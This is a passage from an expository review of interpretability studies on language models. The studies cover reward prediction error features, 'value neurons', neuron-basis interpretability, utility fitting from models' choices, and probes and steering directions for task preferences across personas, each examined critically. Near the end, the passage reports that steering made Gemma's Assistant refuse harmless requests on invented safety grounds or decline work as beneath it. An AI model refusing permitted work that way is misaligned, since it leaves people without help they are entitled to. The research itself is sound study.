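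The Q-learning model fitted Llama's moves best, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 (lower is better). The myopic model scored 2,864, and a model that repeated whichever moves were most frequent scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing. These scores are totals over several thousand moves. On average, Q-learning gave Llama's actual moves only about 2 to 3 per cent more probability than the myopic model did, so the behaviour alone is modest evidence that Llama looks ahead.

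### Finding the error with a sparse autoencoder

Llama has 80 layers, and at each of them the hidden state is a list of 8,192 numbers. Correlating all of these coordinates with the prediction error would mean hundreds of thousands of tests, and a single coordinate may mix several unrelated things. Demircan and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer, on hidden states from the token just before each move. Training minimises

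‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁

where h is the hidden state, z the list of feature activities and ĥ the hidden state rebuilt from them. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the feature activities, so it pushes most of them to zero.

A two-number example shows how this picks out meaningful directions. Suppose some event in the game always moves the hidden state to (3, 3). Two features of length one along the axes could rebuild it with activities of 3 and 3, a total of 6. A single feature of length one along the diagonal needs an activity of only 4.24, so the penalty favours that feature, which then stands for the event. In Llama, a few dozen features per layer were enough for most of the network.

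The training data included two variants of the game in which the payoffs or the routes changed halfway through, because such changes cause large prediction errors. The feature that correlated most strongly with the Q-learning model's error was in layer 34 (correlation 0.58). Its activation rose sharply when Llama reached an unexpected place or received an unexpected payoff.

A correlation of 0.58 means that the error accounts for about a third of the feature's variation. This correlation is also the highest from a search through 80 layers, and a feature that merely registered good outcomes would show some correlation with the error too. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders and probes can yield plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. Demircan and colleagues also tested the feature's causal role.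 Before each move, they replaced the hidden state at layer 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, with this one feature set to zero. Llama then earned significantly fewer points, and the Q-learning model predicted its moves less well. Setting the feature to −10 also weakened later features' correlations with values and prediction errors.

As a control, the researchers switched off the layer-34 feature that had the lowest correlation with the error, and Llama's moves did not become less like Q-learning. Any reconstruction loses some information, but this result rules out that loss alone as the cause of the damage. The control is still fairly easy to pass, because a feature with almost no correlation may seldom be active, and setting it to zero would then change almost nothing. A harder test would switch off an equally active feature that correlates with something else in the game, such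 as the last move.

### Prediction errors with and without reward

In a second task, Llama predicted moves in a game instead of playing it. Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learning programs to find a goal on a five-by-five grid. Each program gained a point for reaching the goal and lost a point for every other step. The researchers gave Llama the record of each program's moves and rewards and asked it to predict the next move. They could read the prediction errors directly from the program instead of inferring them from behaviour. The match was closer than in the first task, and some features from layer 40 onwards had correlations of at least 0.75 with these errors. Switching off four of these features made Llama's predictions significantly worse, while switching off four uncorrelated features in the same layers made little difference. Llama also predicted the same moves less well when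 random rewards replaced the real ones, so its predictions depended on the rewards as well as the pattern of moves.

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of 401 words, produced by a random walk through a hidden network of 15 everyday words in three clusters. Each word had four neighbours, so the highest possible accuracy in predicting the next word was 25 per cent. Llama reached 24.3 per cent. Temporal difference learning can be applied to such a sequence by predicting how often each word will come up in the near future. The resulting table of discounted future visits is called the successor representation. Llama's features correlated more strongly with this table (up to 0.62) than with a table of next-step probabilities (0.49). They also correlated far more strongly with the errors used to learn the successor table (0.60) than with the surprise of each new word (0.18). Switching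 off one feature in layer 64 lowered Llama's accuracy to 18.9 per cent.

The word task shows that a feature can behave like a temporal difference error without having anything to do with reward. The model also may not have used temporal difference learning to form the successor representation, which equals I + γT + γ²T² + …, where T is the table of next-step probabilities and I is the table that counts the current word itself. A model could arrive at the same representation by counting the steps between words and then chaining them together. The comparison with T alone is evidence only against counting without chaining.

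Demircan and colleagues trained new autoencoders for each of the three tasks, so their results don't show whether the model uses the same feature in all of them. They tested only one family of models and could not explain how the earlier layers compute the error. The study dates from October 2024, when Llama 3 70B was a strong open model. Today's models are far more capable and may solve such games differently.

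### Absolute and relative value

A Q-learning model of this kind learns from the absolute size of each reward. People often judge a reward relative to the alternatives instead, and language models often do too. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (May 2024), Hayes, Yax and Palminteri had four chat models choose between slot machines, with the results of earlier rounds in the prompt. In one of the five tasks, eight machines came in fixed pairs with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. Once a model had learned these pairs, the researchers offered it new combinations. A learner that had stored only which machine was better in each pair would prefer the $18 machine, the better of its pair, to the $27 machine, the worse of its pair.

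Hayes and colleagues described the mixture of the two ways of valuing with one number, ω:

v = (1 − ω) x_abs + ω x_rel

Here x_abs places a reward on a scale from 0 to 1 across all rewards seen so far, and x_rel does the same within the current round only. On average, the 18-dollar machine has an x_abs of 3/21, or 0.14, and an x_rel of 1, while the 27-dollar machine has an x_abs of 0.57 and an x_rel of 0. At ω = 0.3, both machines have a value of 0.4 and the learner is indifferent between them. At any higher ω, it prefers the machine that pays less.

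The fitted ω averaged 0.13 when the prompt only listed the payoffs, and 0.26 when it also stated which machine had done better in each round. Adding these comparisons raised the share of best choices from 75 to 82 per cent among the familiar pairs, but lowered it from 77 to 73 per cent among the new combinations.

To see whether the hidden states changed as well, the researchers turned to Gemma-7b, a model from Google without any training for chat. They recorded the final hidden state at the last token before the answer, on 2,800 choices between the eight machines. They then regressed each of its 3,072 coordinates on two variables: the difference in absolute value between the machines on offer and the difference in relative value. With a very strict threshold for significance, the numbers of tuned coordinates were:

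| Prompt | Tuned to absolute value | Tuned to relative value |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs only | 587 (19%) | 117 (4%) |
| Payoffs with comparisons | 59 (2%) | 2,199 (72%) |

The machines and their payoffs were the same in both cases, so a few extra phrases in the prompt largely determined which kind of value the final layer carried. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex also adjust to their context, but they rescale one kind of value rather than replacing it with another.

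However, the final layer at the last token is where the model is about to name a machine, and the regression had no term for that choice. Gemma chose the machine with the higher relative value 91 per cent of the time when the prompt included the comparisons, and 61 per cent of the time when it did not. Many of the 2,199 coordinates may therefore signal the coming choice rather than the value behind it. The researchers call the analysis preliminary, and they did not switch any of these coordinates off.

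In their behavioural results, the chat models learned much faster from outcomes that confirmed their earlier choices (a learning rate of about 0.48) than from outcomes that went against them (0.17). Demircan and colleagues used one learning rate for everything in the two-step game. If Llama has the same bias, their reconstructed errors were slightly wrong, and the feature in layer 34 may correlate more strongly with Llama's own errors than with the reconstructed ones (0.58).

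### The chance of a correct answer

In the games, value was an amount of reward. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) gave language models mathematics problems and other questions with checkable answers. They defined the value of a half-written answer as the probability that the model would reach a correct answer by continuing from there. The two measures can differ, since a player whose best move is certain to earn one point has a low expected reward but a high chance of success.

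Most of the experiments used versions of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that other researchers had trained further by rewarding correct answers. Why should such a model represent its own chance of success? Xu and colleagues give some reasons, which they present as motivation and not as proof. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, the probability π of taking the next step a obeys

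log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

where V(s) is the value of the answer so far, Q(s, a) the value once step a is added, and τ a constant. A model that chooses its steps well therefore contains some information about value. But the formula fixes only the difference between Q and V. If we add 0.2 to both, the probabilities stay the same, so a model could choose well without representing V at all. The researchers also point out that the chance of success is a single number, which a handful of coordinates could hold. That is true, but a network can equally well spread a single number thinly over all its coordinates. Only an experiment can tell.

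Their value probe is a small network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. It reads the language model's hidden state at one layer and outputs a prediction V. Its training minimises the sum of δₜ² over the answer, where

δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) within the answer, and δ = r − V(s_T) at its end

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and γ is practically 1. Suppose a correct answer has two tokens, and the probe outputs 0.4 before the first token, 0.5 after it and 0.9 after the second. The errors are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.18. If the probe had stayed at 0.4 throughout, the errors would have been 0, 0 and 0.6, and their squares would have added up to 0.36. These errors are used to train the probe and are not signals in the language model.

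Xu and colleagues tested the probe on new questions, after the model had read each question but before it started to answer. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a randomly chosen question the model will get right than to a randomly chosen one it will get wrong. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They then ranked the coordinates of the hidden state by the total size of the probe's weights on each and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The AUC barely fell, even when they removed 99 per cent of the coordinates. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons.

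The signal left after pruning is moderate. Across four models and two sets of questions, the AUC averaged 0.67 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.73. This was better than asking the models how confident they were (0.52). But question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both sets of questions. The probes read layers 2 to 4, near the bottom of the network, so they may partly be detecting simple features of hard questions. At the end of the finished answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8, as expected when the whole answer is available.

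The flat pruning curve shows that a few coordinates are enough to predict success. The other coordinates may also hold this information, because a network can hold the same information in many places. Training a new probe on a random 1 per cent of the coordinates would help to show whether the information is confined to a few coordinates or spread across many.

The same coordinates tend to come up again. In Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights, the researchers compared the top 1 per cent before and after the extra training with rewards. About 44 per cent of each set was in the other, which gives an overlap (shared coordinates divided by all coordinates in either set) of 0.28, against 0.005 for random sets. The coordinates that predict success thus seem to date largely from before that training, although a coordinate that is unusual for some other reason could also stay in place from one version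 to the next.

### Switching the value neurons off

To find out whether the model needs these coordinates, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent to zero in one layer at a time and gave the model MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The undamaged model, a 7-billion-weight Qwen, solved 75.2 per cent. The table gives the percentage solved after each ablation:

| Set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
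|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0 | 13.6 | 29.4 | 1.2 |
| Random coordinates | 77.0 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Coordinates from a next-token probe | 76.4 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 75.2 |
| Coordinates with the largest weights | 74.6 | 61.6 | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| Coordinates chosen by Wanda | 74.8 | 48.2 | 67.0 | 73.4 |

The researchers trained the next-token probe to predict the next token instead of success, using the same kind of probe and the same pruning. Wanda is an existing method for finding parts of a network that can be deleted without much harm. No control had nearly as large an effect as the value neurons, although two controls did considerable damage in layer 3.

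Xu and colleagues also checked whether the damage was specific by comparing tasks that require reasoning with tasks that require only recalling a fact, using layer 2 and a probe trained on mathematics. Accuracy fell from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent on the science questions of ARC. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed little, from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on one and from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on the other. The researchers take this as a sign that the coordinates may be tied to reward.

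Answer length offers a simpler explanation. A fact takes a few tokens to state, while a worked solution may take hundreds, and one error can ruin it. If the ablation added a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an error at each token, a 5-token answer would avoid one 99.5 per cent of the time, but a 500-token answer only 61 per cent. General damage would therefore produce the same pattern as damage to a reward signal. Comparing short and long answers of the same kind would help distinguish the two. So would measuring how the ablation changes the model's estimate of its chance of success, because a model that had lost only this estimate should misjudge its chances but might still do the arithmetic correctly.

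Another possible explanation is that the removed coordinates have unusually large values. In many language models, a few coordinates of the hidden state are far larger than the rest, and removing them can disrupt all later processing. Xu and colleagues tested four further sets of such coordinates as controls in layer 2. Removing the "rogue dimensions", extreme coordinates that dominate measures of similarity between hidden states, lowered the MATH500 score to 65.8 per cent. Removing each of the other three sets left it between 73.2 and 76.0 per cent. Size therefore does not easily account for the drop to 37.0 per cent in layer 2. However, the largest drop, to 1.2 per cent, was in layer 5, where the researchers did not run these extra controls.

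The paper describes the ablations as preliminary evidence and leaves two problems open. The value neurons may overlap with coordinates of large magnitude, and a probe trained on a different sample of the model's answers might select different coordinates. The paper acknowledges an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson but does not give its results.

### Prediction errors between paragraphs

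Xu and colleagues measured prediction errors by estimating how much each paragraph of an answer changed the chance of success. At the end of each paragraph, they had the model complete the answer several times from that point and counted how often it was right. If 3 completions in 10 are correct before a paragraph and 8 in 10 after it, the error is +0.5. They then trained a second probe to predict this error from the hidden states, averaged over the paragraph. They pruned this probe as before and called the remaining coordinates dopamine neurons, by analogy with the brain cells that signal reward prediction errors.

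Coordinate 1,517 in layer 5 illustrates the idea. In one example, the model started with a low chance of success but solved the problem, and the coordinate peaked when the model found the decisive step. In another, the model started well but made a mistake, and the coordinate dipped at that point. The same coordinate appeared among the dopamine neurons for a second set of mathematics problems.

Individual examples can look more convincing than the average result. The researchers trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. Even so, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.28 across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.15 when they lowered the cut-off to 0.1. Some layers may do better, but the signal in a typical layer is weak.

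The probe's signal is nevertheless strong enough to be useful. The researchers had three models write four versions of each paragraph and continue from the one the probe scored highest. The models solved an average of 72.3 per cent of the MATH500 problems this way, compared with 66.1 per cent when they continued from a random version and 67.3 per cent when they judged the versions themselves. Here the probe read the best layer rather than an average one.

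The team also tested whether the two kinds of coordinate are connected. Setting the top 20 per cent of value neurons in earlier layers to zero shifted the peaks and dips of coordinate 1,517, while setting a random 20 per cent to zero barely changed them. This is weak evidence for a reward system. Setting just 1 per cent of the value neurons to zero had already severely impaired the smaller model's performance in mathematics, so one would expect removing twenty times as many to disrupt much of the activity in later layers.

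These studies also use "error" in two senses. In the two-step game, a prediction error is used for learning, so a surprising payoff should change the next choice. The paragraph errors measure progress through a single answer, and the experiments don't show that the model uses them to revise an estimate. A feature that responded to phrases typical of a breakthrough or confusion could track these errors quite well.

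### Coordinates and neurons

Xu and colleagues define a neuron as one coordinate of the hidden state. Most researchers who study the insides of language models use the word for a unit inside a layer's feedforward block. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, such a unit multiplies one fixed vector by its activation (a single number) and adds the result to the residual stream. If the vector is (0.5, −1, 0) and the activation is 2, the neuron adds (1, −2, 0). A coordinate of the hidden state is one position in the residual stream's running total, and thousands of neurons and attention blocks may add to it.

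This difference affects what a sparse result means. We could rotate the axes of the residual stream, adjust every weight that reads from it or writes to it, and get a network with the same outputs, apart from some details of normalisation. A quantity stored in one coordinate, as in (2, 0), might then be spread over two, as in (1.41, 1.41). We couldn't do the same with feedforward neurons, because each one passes separately through a non-linear function. Training does make some coordinates of the residual stream special, including the few with very large values. But it would still be surprising for a network to represent its estimated chance of success in a few dozen coordinates, and more surprising than if it used a few feedforward neurons.

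Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because they found feedforward neurons hard to interpret, but several studies from 2026 suggest that these neurons are easier to interpret than they thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with feedforward neurons as with autoencoder features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in one Qwen model have one main function when their positive and negative activations are considered separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single function.

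Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) then studied another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero at each step, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that a neuron responds to from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

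Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in response both to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the author of a Gospel. Its responses would seem arbitrary if one looked only at what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

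These findings concern feedforward neurons, so they don't support the value neurons and dopamine neurons of Xu and colleagues, which are coordinates. They do suggest that a researcher could correlate the prediction errors of the two-step game with the feedforward neurons directly. These neurons are the same in every task, unlike the features of an autoencoder trained for one game, so the researcher could check whether a neuron that follows errors in one game also does so in the next. The search would be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 per cent. Within each family of conventional models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as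 the smallest.

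## Decoding a language model's preferences from its choices

The games and mathematics problems in the previous section came with a score. Most requests to a language model do not, so researchers have to infer from the model's behaviour which requests it values, meaning which ones it prefers. They offer the model many pairs of options and record its choices, as Padoa-Schioppa and Assad did with juice. The researchers then compute a utility for each option, a number chosen so that the utilities together account for the observed choices as well as possible. Finally, they train a linear probe to predict the utilities from the model's hidden states.

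### From choices to utilities

A language model usually samples its next token from the probabilities it computes, so it may choose task A over task B one time and B over A the next. The logistic choice model uses how often the language model chooses each task to estimate the difference between their utilities. It is the softmax rule from the learning studies, with utilities in place of Q values and β set to 1, so the utility of A minus the utility of B equals the log odds of choosing A over B.

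Suppose a model chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so A's utility exceeds B's by ln 4, or about 1.39. If the model also chooses B over C 80 per cent of the time, the three utilities could be 2.77, 1.39 and 0. The rule then predicts that the model will choose A over C 94 per cent of the time. If it chooses A over C only half the time, no three utilities can fit all three rates. The quality of the fit therefore shows how consistent the preferences are.

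When the answer is a single token, such as "A" or "B", researchers with access to the model's output scores don't need repeated trials. The model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and the gap between two logits is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one token over the other. A gap of 1.39 again means an 80 per cent chance of choosing the higher-scoring option. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses this gap as its basic measure of preference, but describes such choices as quick associations rather than deliberate reasoning.

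Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied utility fitting to 23 language models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. Their choice model is Thurstonian, which means that it uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. Each outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ²:

P(choose x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

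For a choice probability of 80 per cent, the bracket has to equal 0.84. The means are then 0.84 apart if both variances are 0.5, and 1.68 apart if both are 2. The same probability can therefore come from a small gap between two stable utilities or a larger gap between two variable ones. Comparisons with other outcomes help to distinguish these cases.

There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. To avoid testing them all, Mazeika and colleagues began with a random selection, fitted the utilities, and then chose further pairs whose estimated utilities were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. A choice between outcomes with very different utilities, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact, would reveal very little. They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random preferences would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples,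 but the rate was below 1 per cent in the largest models.

### Position, wording and real choices

Models sometimes choose an answer for its label or position. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever one was option A. It always took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model may keep answering "A" when it is indifferent. They therefore presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices left out of the fit.

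However, averaging across the two orders can make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose the gap in utility is 0.5 and coming first adds 2. The model chooses the better option 92 per cent of the time when it comes first and 18 per cent when it comes second. The average is 55 per cent, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.21. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by including a term for position in a logistic choice model.

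The models' answers had no consequences in the study by Mazeika and colleagues, so it measured stated preferences. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose tasks and then required the models to carry them out. When the models could choose between a shorter and a longer version of a task, they took the shorter one more often if the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative. More capable models again had more consistent preferences. But utilities inferred from one kind of choice may not apply to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences inferred from direct questions did not consistently account for how the models behaved in strategic games.

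### A probe for utility

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the model's hidden states. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the hidden states contain enough information to reconstruct the preferences. However, a probe could predict utility from the topic of each outcome without finding anything the model uses to choose.

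Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tried to settle this question in two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They assembled 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Each prompt contained two tasks, and the model had to choose one and complete it. They fitted utilities to these choices, then gave the model each task alone and recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt. With no second task in the prompt, this state could not reflect a comparison or a choice, so the probe is meant to detect offer value, in the terms of the juice experiments.

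Gemma's hidden state has 5,376 coordinates, more than the 5,000 tasks available for training, so the researchers restrained the probe with ridge regression, which minimises

Σ(u − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where u is a task's utility and w·h + b is the probe's prediction. The last term penalises large weights. The researchers tested the probe on new tasks, with utilities from a separate round of choices. The correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they left one of 14 topics out of training and tested the probe on that topic, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. (The target was the model's own choices. Predicting what human raters prefer is a different problem, on which a linear probe in Kirin (2026), *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, was right for about 61 per cent of pairs.)

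A probe can reach high correlations by recognising the kind of task. If a model tends to choose mathematics tasks and avoid harmful requests, a probe that detects those two categories will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a baseline probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into numbers that summarise its content. The probes on Gemma and Qwen both did better than this baseline, especially on unseen topics.

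The comparison depends on how strong the baseline is. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier forum report from the same project, used a very small text encoder, which reached a correlation of only 0.35 on unseen topics, compared with 0.82 for Gemma. After a reader objected, the author tried the much larger encoder that the paper later used. Its correlation came close to the 0.63 that the author had obtained from the pre-trained version of Gemma, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. A good description of the text therefore accounts for much of the signal. The remaining gap could mean that Gemma represents value, or just that it represents some relevant features of the tasks better than the encoder does.

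### Evaluative and descriptive representations

Gilg and colleagues call a representation descriptive if it records what something is like, and evaluative if it records how good the thing is for the system and helps determine what the system chooses. That an ice cream is cold is a description. That it is good is an evaluation. They propose three criteria for an evaluative representation:

- Changing it changes the system's choices.
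- It changes when the system's preferences change, even if the object stays the same.
- It has the same meaning in different contexts, so that things with little else in common can all register as good.

### Steering the choice

To test whether the probe's direction affects choice, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma two tasks in one prompt. They added the direction to the hidden states at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other. At the greatest strength, the added vector was 6 per cent as long as the average hidden state. In layer 23, this changed the probability of choosing a given task from about 1 per cent when they steered against it to about 99 per cent when they steered towards it. In the logistic model, this corresponds to a change in the utility gap from −4.6 to +4.6. A random direction of the same length had no effect.

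Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless, although Gemma's least preferred tasks are harmful ones. Steering only one of the two tasks had roughly half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, lowering the value of one worked much better than raising it, perhaps because Gemma already values most harmless tasks highly.

The earlier forum report found a much weaker effect. On 300 pairs, steering changed the probability of choosing a task by only about 17 per cent, and the author called the causal evidence weak. The two experiments differ in three ways:

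| | Forum report | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Apparently 31, where the probe predicted best | 23, where steering worked best |
| Strength | 3% of the average length | Up to 6% |
| Pairs | 300 on which the model's choices were divided | 150, balanced between harmful and harmless tasks |

Gilg and colleagues do not explain the difference, but their results suggest that the layer matters most. When they steered at 20 layers, the effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26, a range that excludes layer 32, the best layer for reading the utilities. Steering strength alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the effect in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* had already peaked at 3 per cent. The selection of pairs may have contributed. Some of the 300 pairs looked evenly balanced only because the model always chose whichever task came first, and a strong position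 bias leaves less room for value to influence the choice.

Another experiment suggests why steering fails in late layers. Gilg and colleagues ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied the hidden state at the token that closes the user's message from one run into the other. If this state carries the choice, the copy should reverse the model's answer. Copying had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed more than half of the answers in layers 28 to 34, and had almost no effect again from layer 35. Gemma seems to represent the value of each task at its own tokens, then form the choice at the end of the message. Changing the task tokens after that is too late to affect the choice. This order resembles that in the small networks of Battista and colleagues, where tuning to offer value peaked before tuning to choice.

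In a pilot study with ten pairs of tasks, steering changed Qwen's choice probabilities by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma, although the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. The criterion about choice has therefore been met in only one model. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes each token, and other researchers have found such models harder to steer with a single direction.

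The second limit is that Gemma doesn't need the direction to make its choices. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the hidden states, the model made the same choice in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. When they removed a random direction instead, only 75 to 97 per cent of choices stayed the same. They suggest that the choice also depends on many other directions, or that removing one direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to have much effect. Adding the direction can control the choice, but this does not show that the model relies on it when unsteered.

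### Changing what the model prefers

If a probe only tracked a task's content, its score for that task should stay the same when the model's preferences change. Gilg and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt. For tasks about the subject mentioned, the change in the probe's score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose the task. The correlation was still 0.86 when the prompt concerned cheese and the task was, for example, a mathematics problem about cheese, where the model's preferences about cheese and mathematics could conflict.

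They also gave the models a ten-sentence biography and changed only one sentence, which expressed either a liking or a dislike for something. Out of 50 tasks, the one that matched this sentence had the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

The most striking test used an "evil" persona, a character who enjoys cruelty and is disgusted by helpful work. The researchers took 500 harmful requests and wrote a harmless version of each on the same topic, with the help of a language model. They supplied an answer that fulfilled each request and read the probe at the end of that answer. The table gives the average score of the harmful version minus that of the harmless one, for Gemma and for the text encoder:

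| Probe trained on | No persona | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's hidden states | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the probe on Gemma scored the harmful version higher. The probe on the text encoder, given the same conversation, still scored the harmless version higher. Gilg and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the probe on Gemma decodes an evaluation, because a description of the text was not enough to produce the reversal.

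The contrast is less sharp than the change of sign suggests. The encoder's score also rose substantially, from −3.23 to −1.01, so the persona's influence is partly visible in the text. The difference between harmful and harmless tasks changed sign only in Gemma at the end of the answer. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, it shrank towards zero. The cheese and biography tests are broader evidence for this criterion because they worked in both models.

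### True and false statements

To test the criterion of consistent meaning, the researchers used statements that both models could reliably identify as true or false. The probe separated the true statements from the false ones, although it had been trained only on utilities for tasks. The average scores differed by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the probe would put a random true statement and a random false one in the expected order about 91 per cent of the time in Gemma and 82 per cent in Qwen. When the prompt described a compulsive liar, the order reversed in Gemma, with a difference of −1.84 standard deviations.

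This is a large step from the training tasks, but the text encoder's probe separated true from false statements about as well, and it also reversed the order when the prompt required lies. The result therefore shows that a probe for task preferences can pick up something broader, but not that it is specific to how Gemma evaluates its options. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder's probe may itself have become partly evaluative, because it was trained on the same utilities. That would make it a harder baseline to beat than a purely descriptive one, and a tie would be difficult to interpret.

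### Seven personas

A model's preferences depend on the character it plays. To find out whether different characters' preferences share an internal representation, Gilg and colleagues compared Gemma's default Assistant with six personas: an evil character, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. They measured the preferences of 16 candidates and picked personas whose preferences differed clearly. No two of the final seven had utilities that correlated above 0.51.

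The researchers trained the probe on the Assistant and applied it to hidden states recorded under each of the other personas. A probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences would do well only on personas with similar preferences, so the baseline is the correlation between the two personas' utilities. For the evil persona this was −0.15, but the probe's predictions correlated with the evil persona's utilities at +0.24. The researchers also trained probes on the other personas, and the probes beat the baseline in all 42 combinations of training and test persona.

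A correlation of 0.24 explains only about 6 per cent of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. The sign also seems to depend on details of the procedure, because a similar probe in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* had a correlation of −0.16 for the same character. Across the 30 combinations without the Assistant, the probes' predictions correlated more strongly with the utilities of the persona used for training (0.67 on average) than with those of the persona being tested (0.43). The probes therefore pick up something that the personas share, but also a good deal that is specific to one persona.

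Training on several personas helps separate the two. With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation for new personas rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four.

Steering with the direction from the Assistant's probe controlled the choices of all six other personas, moving the probability of choosing a task from about 5 to about 95 per cent on average. A direction can evidently strongly affect a persona's choices even when it predicts that persona's preferences poorly.

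### Preference or compliance

The persona prompts state the preferences. The evil character's prompt describes a wish to help with threats and sabotage, so a direction that measured how well a task fits the prompt would also favour harmful tasks under that persona. Open-ended conversations seem to support the view that steering along the direction makes the model comply more closely with its persona prompt. When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma in the positive direction under the evil prompt, a language model judge rated its answers as more evil, with the average score rising from 3.1 to 4.9. The same steering did not make the default Assistant evil.

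The researchers' best evidence against the compliance explanation comes from the choices between tasks. The evil persona chose the harmless task when they steered towards it. If the direction increased compliance, steering should have pushed the persona towards the harmful task, whichever task's tokens they changed. They also moved the persona prompt to an earlier message, so that it was no longer next to the tasks. Steering then moved the choice probability from 10 to 90 per cent, almost the same range as before (6 to 94 per cent).

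The probe was trained on the Assistant, which had no persona prompt to comply with, so its training also counts against the compliance explanation. In open-ended conversations, strong steering in either direction made the Assistant comply less with the user. Negative steering made it refuse harmless requests on invented safety grounds, and positive steering made it turn down work as beneath it.

Some tests use models with a character trained into their weights instead of a persona prompt, but their results conflict. In a smaller Llama model, a probe trained on the standard version predicted the preferences of all eleven character versions better than the standard version's own utilities did, at the best layer for each. When the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, however, the probe from the ordinary Assistant correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and a probe trained on the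 sadist correlated at +0.05 with the Assistant's. The shared representation may therefore be limited to some models or some ways of creating a persona.

Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out every explanation based on instructions or on how much a task stands out in the prompt. A commenter on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* had proposed one such explanation, that the direction might mark whatever is likely to appear in the answer. The author replied that the probe learns from tasks presented one at a time, with no choice to make. This reply addresses the probe's training but not the steering results, because marking a task as the subject of the coming answer would also make the model choose it.

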